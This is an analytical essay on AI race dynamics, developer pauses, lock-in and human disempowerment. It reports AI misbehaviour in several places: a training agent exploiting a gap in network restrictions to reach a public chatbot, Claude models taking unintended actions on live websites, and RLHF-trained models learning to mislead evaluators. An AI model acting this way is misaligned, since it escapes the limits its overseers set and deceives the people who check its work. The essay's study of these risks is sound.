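OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also introduced monitoring tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

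The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It later ended internet access during frontier training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites ("Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", October 2026).

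These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer will stop while its rivals continue. However, both of OpenAI's pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong. A company also has selfish reasons to fix a security failure, because such failures can bring lawsuits and investigations. The race models mostly concern a harder case, in which nothing has gone wrong yet and most of the harm would fall on other people.

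Some employees thought the companies were doing too little about safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, "AISN #81", September 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns", October 2026). Employees' accounts are useful evidence of how careful a company is, but weaker evidence of how it would have behaved without competitors.

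### Calls for a slowdown

Company leaders blamed competition, or at least asked for help restraining it. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together. On 12 September Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools for a slowdown. The companies kept building, and the September accord between the White House and the industry did not limit their speed.

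Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's statement. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he again cited the American lead over China and said critics were raising dangers that "won't happen". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies considered the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

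Only one of Trump's two reasons for not slowing down is about a race with China. The other, that the dangers are imaginary, would apply even if China had no AI industry. In the two-team model, the further ahead a team is, the more care it can take without losing its lead, so a large American lead would be a reason to take more care. To justify racing despite such a lead, Trump would have to believe that the lead is fragile, or that a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster.

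*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes harms that the simple models leave out. Racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and the secrecy it encourages would make public debate about the risks harder.

### Promises that depend on rivals

At least two developers have loosened a safety commitment and cited competitors as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

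Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This closely resembles the two-team model, in which a developer takes more care when it has a lead.

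The companies see it differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its commitment to scaling AI safely has not changed. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, after a security incident rather than a rival's release. In November it announced that it would review models more strictly before using or releasing them.

Anthropic has also long argued that competition can make developers more careful. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes Amodei's hope that a leading company that cares about safety can influence how the rest behave. This could work if customers, regulators or talented researchers prefer careful companies, which the models rule out by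 treating safety only as a disadvantage. But the same reasoning gives a careful company a reason to keep up with careless ones, and Anthropic dropped its promise while keeping up.

### A race or ordinary haste?

When a company blames competition for dropping a rule, that is only weak evidence that competition was the cause, because the company may have wanted to drop an expensive rule anyway. A call for everyone to slow down may be sincere, but making one carries little risk when nobody expects a slowdown, and critics suspect that established companies want rules that keep newcomers out. Overconfidence, investors' deadlines and ambition could all produce the same carelessness.

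The first atomic bomb shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some of his colleagues still worried until the first test. Fear of a German bomb helps explain why they carried on. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the test took place in July. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent. If the race with Germany had been the only cause, the scientists should have become more careful at that point. However, the United States was still at war with Japan, so they had other reasons to hurry.

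A similar test for AI would look at what a developer does when a rival has a sudden setback. A developer that was rushing because of the rival should then test its models for longer, while one that was rushing to meet its own deadlines should hardly change its behaviour. The US government created something like this test in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two of its best models for 18 days. But the order did not stop Anthropic from developing new models. OpenAI was also under government pressure to limit its own release that month, which could explain any extra caution it showed.

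Researchers would need records from many such events, showing how long the developer tested each new model, how much computing power went to safety work and how often managers waived a rule. They would also have to predict the direction of the change in advance, since a company that falls behind might either take more risks or give up. The outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect some of these figures and, if the companies allowed it, publish them.

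## Would power stay divided, and what kinds of rule could follow?

Whether power would stay divided depends on how far ahead the winner of an AI race was and what it could do before its rivals caught up. Most models of an AI race end when one developer wins, but a real developer might win by a few weeks and find that its rivals had nearly the same AI.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Whether a lead is decisive depends less on its length than on what the leader can do with it. A three-month lead might be enough if it produced a way to disable every rival's weapons, while a ten-year lead in translation software would not be.

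Bostrom expects one project to pull ahead mainly because AI could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He observes that in past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. If the AI transition takes decades, many projects will be going through it at the same time. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. He thinks a transition of months or years could go either way.

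A lead could also compound through the intelligence recursion described earlier. The leader could then stop publishing its methods, guard its models more closely and hinder its competitors.

The United States is a counterexample. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom suggests that human leaders hold back because they fear losing what they have, need to keep their allies and supporters together, and care less about extra power once they have a lot. An AI with its own aims might have none of these reasons, but a president or chief executive with obedient AI would still have some. The United States also had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so it had invented the bomb well before it had enough of them to dominate anyone.

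Even if several projects reached superintelligence together, Bostrom thinks the resulting multipolar world might later become a singleton. A further invention could give one power the decisive advantage that superintelligence had not. One economy could outgrow all the others. Or, least violently, the powers could merge by treaty, since AI might make it much easier to check that everyone was keeping their promises.

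### How a lead grows

Suppose a rival is six months behind. The leader's AI then makes its research four times as fast for a year, while the rival continues at the old pace. In that year the leader makes four years of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap becomes

0.5 + 4 − 1 = 3.5 years of progress at the old pace

The leader's gap over a rival would keep growing only if something, such as a shortage of chips, kept the rival from speeding up. Otherwise, a rival that starts six months behind should build the same research AI six months after the leader does. If that AI makes progress four times as fast, the leader makes two years of progress in those six months while the rival makes half a year, so the gap widens from half a year of progress to two years. After that, both move at the faster speed and the gap stops growing. The rival can then cover two years of progress in six months,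 so it is still six months behind on the calendar.

The table gives the gap after a year for different speed-ups, in years of progress at the old pace.

| Speed-up | Rival does not get it | Rival gets it after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A side that stays the same number of months behind can therefore fall further behind in ability. If both sides worked ten times as fast, a six-month delay would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The British tests of network break-ins showed that a fairly short delay can already matter a great deal in hacking. It matters less for anything that takes years to build, such as an army of robots.

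### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees there. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attribute 80% of it to help from AI.

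The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the test results, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

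OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's own agents completed research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure AI's share of all research at the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which would affect the comparison with March.

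OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This figure is based on the researchers' opinions, but it is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

People disagree about how quickly AI research will accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that such extrapolations rely on tidy benchmark tasks. One of them implies that the best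 AI should now complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that in real research OpenAI's agents are that reliable only on tasks 1/133 as long, or about 12 minutes.

Both sets of figures can be right. An agent may finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still need a person to check which ones it got right. That checking is probably one reason researchers with such capable agents work perhaps twice as fast rather than ten times. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar result at the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that they could not yet automate that work. A fourfold speed-up held by one developer for a year is still hypothetical.

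### What helps rivals catch up

Leads in AI have so far been short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical delay at 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average of four months.

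The delay is longer in at least one dangerous field. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for hacking performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

The leading companies are even closer to one another. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. If one of them found a way to speed up research, the others would probably be only a little behind. The right-hand column of the table is therefore more realistic at present than the middle one.

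These comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Rivals learn from a released model by studying it and training their own models on its answers. A company that kept its best research AI for internal use would earn less from customers but give competitors much less to copy. The gap between public models might then stay at three months while the gap between the companies' best models grew.

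Espionage could close a hidden gap. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. A stolen AI model would be more than a design, because the government that received it could put it to work on research the same day if it had the chips to run it.

The United States is well ahead in chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what became available in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because more of its chips are weak. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, China also has just three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction. If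 each country used all its computing power to run the same stolen model, the United States could run about seven copies for every one that China ran.

America's 72% of the world's computing power is divided among several companies, however. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own much of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent a lot of what they use. If four companies split the American share equally, each would have 18% of the world total. Each would still have more than China, but its lead would be much smaller than the national one. The US government could restore the larger lead by merging the companies' projects, but that would bring back the dangers of a single project.

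Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of the chips, so more computing power has not led directly to better models. Computing power may matter more once AI does most of the research, because a developer with seven times as many chips could then run roughly seven times as many AI researchers, and a rival could not make up the difference by hiring people.

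Physical limits would slow the leader too. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and an AI that thinks faster does not make the chips run faster. Suppose experiments take up 30% of a project's time and AI makes all the other work ten times as fast. The project then takes 37% of the original time (30% for experiments and 7% for everything else), so it runs about 2.7 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the project would run only about 3.3 times as fast. To go faster than that, the leader would have to run fewer or smaller experiments, or get more chips.

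Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. But new factories and power stations take years to build, and a leader would need many more of both to turn clever designs into military dominance. Rivals could watch much of this construction by satellite, which would give them time to respond.

One project could pull far ahead if AI took over nearly all research, needed few experiments and stayed secret. But on the evidence of late 2026, a handful of companies in two countries seem likely to reach each new level of AI capability within months of one another. That would keep power divided among those who already have it, but we can infer little from that about how they would use it on everyone else.

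### Five kinds of rule

The table describes five orders that could follow. They can overlap or turn into one another.

| Kind of rule | Who decides | What keeps it in place | How it might end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant state or group | Its leaders, on behalf of everyone | Superior AI, weapons and surveillance | Its leaders split, share power, or lose control of their AI |
| A few tightly controlled blocs | Each bloc's rulers | Deterrence abroad and surveillance at home | War, reform within a bloc, or one bloc pulls ahead |
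| Rule by companies | Executives and large shareholders | Everyone else's dependence on their AI | Governments seize the companies or break them up |
| Nominal human authority | AI systems, with formal human approval | People cannot judge the AI's decisions or manage without it | People relearn the work, or the AI stops asking |
| A lasting balance of free societies | Voters and the governments they elect | Good defences and citizens' continuing influence | Conquest, a coup, or a slow loss of that influence |

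*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop of about 30 participants in Ottawa in March 2025, where Canadian officials and researchers considered some of these possibilities. In the "hyperpower" scenario, one actor controls the only superintelligence, and the main risk is global tyranny. In "hypercompetition", two or more actors each control one, and the main risk is a war fought at machine speed. Participants also considered a superintelligence that nobody controls, in which case none of the human arrangements in the table would last long.

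**One dominant state or group.** A state could dominate others without occupying them. It could leave their governments in place and forbid them only to build advanced AI or certain weapons, and many people might barely notice. But they would have no way to object if it later forbade more. This would be a problem even if the dominant state were a democracy. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if it ruled the world under its present constitution, the other 96% would have no vote.

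**A few tightly controlled blocs.** Like deterrence, rivalry would protect the blocs from one another but would not protect citizens from their own rulers, who could cite the outside threat to justify surveillance. The Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe, which was somewhat like this, collapsed in 1989 after Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue its governments from their own people. Rulers with AI police that reliably followed orders to use force against citizens would depend less on a foreign army and be harder to remove.

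**Rule by companies.** Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in 2023 that technology companies already hold the kind of power that once belonged to states, and called this order "technopolar". Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, are less convinced that companies will replace states. They expect the two to both compete and depend on each other. Governments need private AI to police, tax and fight, and companies need governments for courts, contracts and permission to operate.

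The events of 2026 mostly support them, since the American government could shut off Anthropic's models but still had uses for them. A company can still rule for a long time if the state finds it convenient. The East India Company governed much of India with its own army for about a century, until the British Crown took over in 1858 after a large rebellion. The change did not give Indians a say, because the new government was also foreign.

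**Nominal human authority.** Any of the other orders could become this one if its leaders slowly lost influence, as described earlier, and came to approve whatever AI recommended. This may not require superintelligence. One scenario at the Ottawa workshop included gradual disempowerment even though AI was still short of human ability across the board and mostly did what its users wanted.

Immanuel Kant made the classic case for **a lasting balance of free societies** in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted a federation of free republics without a world state, because he thought a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then fall into anarchy. Later research gives him some support, finding that established democracies have rarely fought one another. But China, one of the two leading AI powers, is not a democracy, so this order would require a large political change as well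 as a military balance.

It is also the most demanding order in the table, because the societies have to stay safe from one another and each has to stay free internally, even though AI may make rulers less dependent on their citizens. None of the workshop's superintelligence scenarios looks like this, but the organisers chose scenarios to expose neglected risks, so its absence is not evidence that it is impossible.

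### Could an order become permanent?

All five orders could end, as every past regime could, because rulers die, their successors want something different, supporters defect, or foreigners win a war. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes of change, which would lock in an order that later generations could not undo.

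The argument has three steps. The first is that an institution could preserve its goals exactly. People forget and reinterpret goals, but computers can store a detailed statement of values, or an entire AI that understands them, in many places and repair damaged copies by comparing them. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at the same point before the next check. A majority would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and more copies would reduce this further.

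The institution could then have AI systems pursue those goals without aging or changing the goals. If one system began to drift from them, the others could compare it with the stored original and reset it. If a question arose that the founders had not foreseen, the institution could restart an early copy and ask it. A dictator could this way leave behind a government that kept applying his views after he died.

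Finally, the institution would need protection. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years or longer. Lock-in could therefore happen even in a divided world, because several rivals could create such an institution together, for example by giving AI systems they all trusted the power to enforce a treaty forever.

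The paper claims that lock-in would be technically feasible, which does not mean that anyone will choose it. Some founders would want their descendants to be free to revise the rules, although a dictator probably would not. There are also good reasons to doubt parts of the argument. It assumes that developers will learn to make AI reliably pursue a given goal, which they cannot do today. Error correction protects data against random damage, but every copy would still contain any mistake the founders made at the start. An early copy might also change its mind after learning what had happened since it was made.

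Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this century may be the most important ever uses the idea of lock-in. Before the 2022 paper appeared, his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* called lock-in one of the series' weakest points and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy", with no in-depth technical report behind it. The paper supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about millions of years.

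A much shorter lock-in would still be bad for the people living under it, and it would be much easier to achieve. To last a century, a regime would need to manage a few successions and keep its police loyal, but it would not need perfect copies of its values. Some dynasties did both for centuries without AI.

How long single rule lasts also affects how much people should worry about losing a divided world. Suppose a divided world has a 1% chance each year of falling under one ruler. If such rule always lasts, the chance that it has begun within a century is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If instead such rule has a 4% chance of breaking up each year, the world will spend about a fifth of its time under one ruler in the long run. People who think a tyranny would be temporary can therefore reasonably accept more risk of one to avoid a war than people who expect lock-in.

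## Can people keep authority when their work is no longer needed?

Any of these orders could take shape in an economy that no longer needs most people's work. In his chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people in such an economy to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the unwanted horses to meatpackers.

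If anyone could copy AI workers cheaply, employers would pay a person little more than the cost of running a machine that did the same job. That could be less than the person needs to live on.

Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can own capital and could live on the income from it if their work were no longer needed. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, explains that he assumes light regulation and secure property rights. Under those conditions, the owners of capital receive all the income, so people who own some capital become very rich. Everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If every new person or AI also receives a share from a common pool, the population grows until resources run short, and AIs can multiply much faster than people.

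Unenhanced humans might then become "idle rentiers", scraping by on savings or state support and unable to afford the advanced technology around them. The guide *Superintelligence 18* doubts this, arguing that people would do well if they had some investments, kept most of them safe from theft and manipulation, and did not have too many children.

Whether people could keep their investments safe depends on politics. Unlike horses, people have property, votes and the ability to fight back, but all three have depended partly on the value of human work.

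### Work

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AI increases the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage recovers completely. But if *b* is only 0.3, perhaps because land limits production too, the wage ends up about 21% below its original level. Better technology could make up the difference, so Epoch AI calls the fall in wages plausible rather than certain.

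*What will remain for people to do* argues that some paid work would survive even if AI were more productive at everything, for three reasons. AI might be so valuable in some tasks that it would make economic sense to leave others to people. Customers might prefer a human performer or nurse. And people might insist that a human make certain moral decisions, such as sentencing a criminal. Sentencing would leave the judge with real authority, but a country needs few judges. Jobs that survive for the other two reasons might not provide a living wage or any influence.

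People's taste for human work could in theory keep wages high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers people who can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and 1 unit from human labour:

*u* = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods people consume, and *L* is the amount of human services. If both are 1, competitive prices give labour about 9% of spending. If *K* increases to 5 while *L* stays at 1, labour's share rises to 52%, and if *K* increases to 10, it rises to 99%. People then have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, so they bid for the scarce human services. Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run. The example would also no longer hold if AI kept inventing new things people wanted.

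Even if new jobs eventually appear, workers could wait a long time for them. In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point to Britain between 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose rapidly but real wages stagnated. Workers lacked the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

### Property

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that living on what they own would not keep people in charge once their work is no longer needed. He compares humanity with the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had become a minor force at best, even in countries that changed peacefully.

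One reason was that factories and railways earned much more than farmland. Landowners could have invested in them, but it is hard to buy a share of every promising business before it grows. Even today, an index fund misses most start-ups. Investors also cannot tell exactly what a new venture will earn, so they cannot claim all of its profits, and some go to the people who run it. Millidge expects that in an AI economy, some profits will go to independent AI agents, which would then invest the money themselves.

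Even if AIs keep only 1% of the value in each round of growth, people's share falls to about 90% after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred. If AIs keep half, that share falls to 0.1% after ten rounds. Millidge expects this disempowerment to be relative, with people living better than they do today. They might lose control of the economy even if they still owned most companies, because managers know much more than shareholders about what a company is doing.

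Econlib (2016) takes the opposite view in a response to Robin Hanson, who imagined a future in which copies of human minds do the work while people retire on their investments. It argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalised, because they would be "ultimately in charge". This is fair for ownership on that scale, but it assumes that the owners can enforce their claims.

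Millidge's comparison also fits a conflict among people better than one between people and AI, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were human. If AI systems reliably obey their owners and cannot own anything, the gains will go to the founders of AI companies rather than to the AIs, and ordinary savers will be in the aristocrats' position. Millidge would prevent AI systems from acting independently over long periods, which would stop the gains from going to AI systems but not from going to founders.

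Governments may also find it easy to seize property from owners who do not manage it. *The Emergence of Strong Property Rights* (Rajan and Zingales, 2003) suggests from English history that property became safer once its owners managed it better than the state could. A government that seized a well-run estate would lose the skill that made it profitable, but it would lose no such skill by seizing shares from people who only collected the dividends.

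### Votes

In a democracy, owners can defend their property by voting. Oil-rich states are the best-studied comparison for a government that can prosper without its people's work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this comparison to AI and call the result the "intelligence curse".

The theory goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy observed that a government with large oil revenues can expand without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to ignore them, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

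Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tracked countries over time with data going back to 1800 and found no such tendency.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenues that foreign companies had mostly kept until then. This suggests that it matters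 whether AI profits go to the state or to companies. If companies kept the profits, the government would still depend on its taxpayers, though the companies might gain a lot of influence over it.

The effect also varies by region. Smith and Waldner argue that it is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. The United States and Canada produced a lot of oil and stayed democratic.

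These studies give some reassurance to people who already live in democracies, because the strongest findings are about dictatorships surviving, not democracies collapsing. But even the richest oil states have needed people as police, soldiers and officials. A state with advanced AI might not, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger.

The history of the vote gives more support to the idea that rights follow usefulness. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, 2008) argues that rulers who relied on mass armies needed conscripts to fight hard, and sometimes had to share power to persuade them. In 1918, near the end of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. But Prussia had conscription for most of the 19th century and still gave wealthy taxpayers' votes more weight until 1918. New Zealand's women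 won the vote in 1893 without fighting in a mass army.

Taxation can also make people demand a say. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a Congolese city where officials collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents there were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This evidence is unusually direct, but it concerns a first tax in a weak state rather than the end of income tax in a strong one.

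Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's output and the government taxes their income at 30%. It collects 18% of output. If their share falls to 10%, the same tax raises only 3%. Even a tax rate of 100% could not make up the loss, and people would work less as the rate rose. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a labour tax could raise, as a share of output:

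(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If *ε* is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5% of output to about 9% as workers' share falls from 60% to 10%.

The government could bring the total back to 18% of output with an additional tax of about 17% on the other 90% of income. But five-sixths of the total would then come from the owners of capital, who might be few and able to threaten to leave, so officials would have a strong reason to keep them happy.

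Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without working. In most democracies they do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect pensions. If almost nobody worked, voters would have no such allies among the people who produced the wealth.

### Force

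If owners and voters lose in court and at the ballot box, they can threaten disorder. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that European elites shared the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have promised to redistribute wealth instead, but once the unrest ended, they could have broken that promise more easily than they could have taken back the vote.

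That bargain depended on crowds being dangerous to rulers. A ruler with enough police robots that never refused to shoot would have less to fear from crowds. People would have a much better chance of winning legal limits on such robots while governments still needed human police.

### Judgement

People could keep their property and votes and still lose authority if they let AI do their thinking. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for this in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered.

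A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate this potential in each relevant conversation, from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might severely distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically the AI agreed with a belief the user already had, such as a conviction that government agents were following them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those on software development.

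The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice do not tell the AI.

Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which suggests that some people like being told what to think. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation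 separately, so it cannot show whether people become less independent over time. It also offers little evidence about citizens' influence on government.

Experts supervising AI may also defer to it even when they have the training and information to spot its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

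Oversight is harder when the overseer cannot easily check the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval and gave evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more often on a programming task.

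Automated systems can act too fast for people to stop them, even when people know something is wrong. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes. Staff could not find the cause in time, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

AI can mislead people, but it can also help them judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. Two AI models that could read the stories argued for opposite answers. People who followed the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. This is encouraging, but the questions had known answers, which political decisions often lack.

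### What one state could do alone

A single government could try to protect its citizens without waiting for a treaty. Some measures would work less well if AI companies moved their profits or data centres abroad, while others would hardly be affected.

| Remedy | Effect of capital flight | Other main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or a public fund for every citizen | Small if the fund owns foreign shares, larger while taxes pay for it | Managers or the government may keep control |
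| Higher tax on AI companies' profits | Large, since companies can report profits elsewhere | Government comes to depend on a few companies |
| Tax on the use of AI | Small, since the tax follows the customer | Users can run models themselves |
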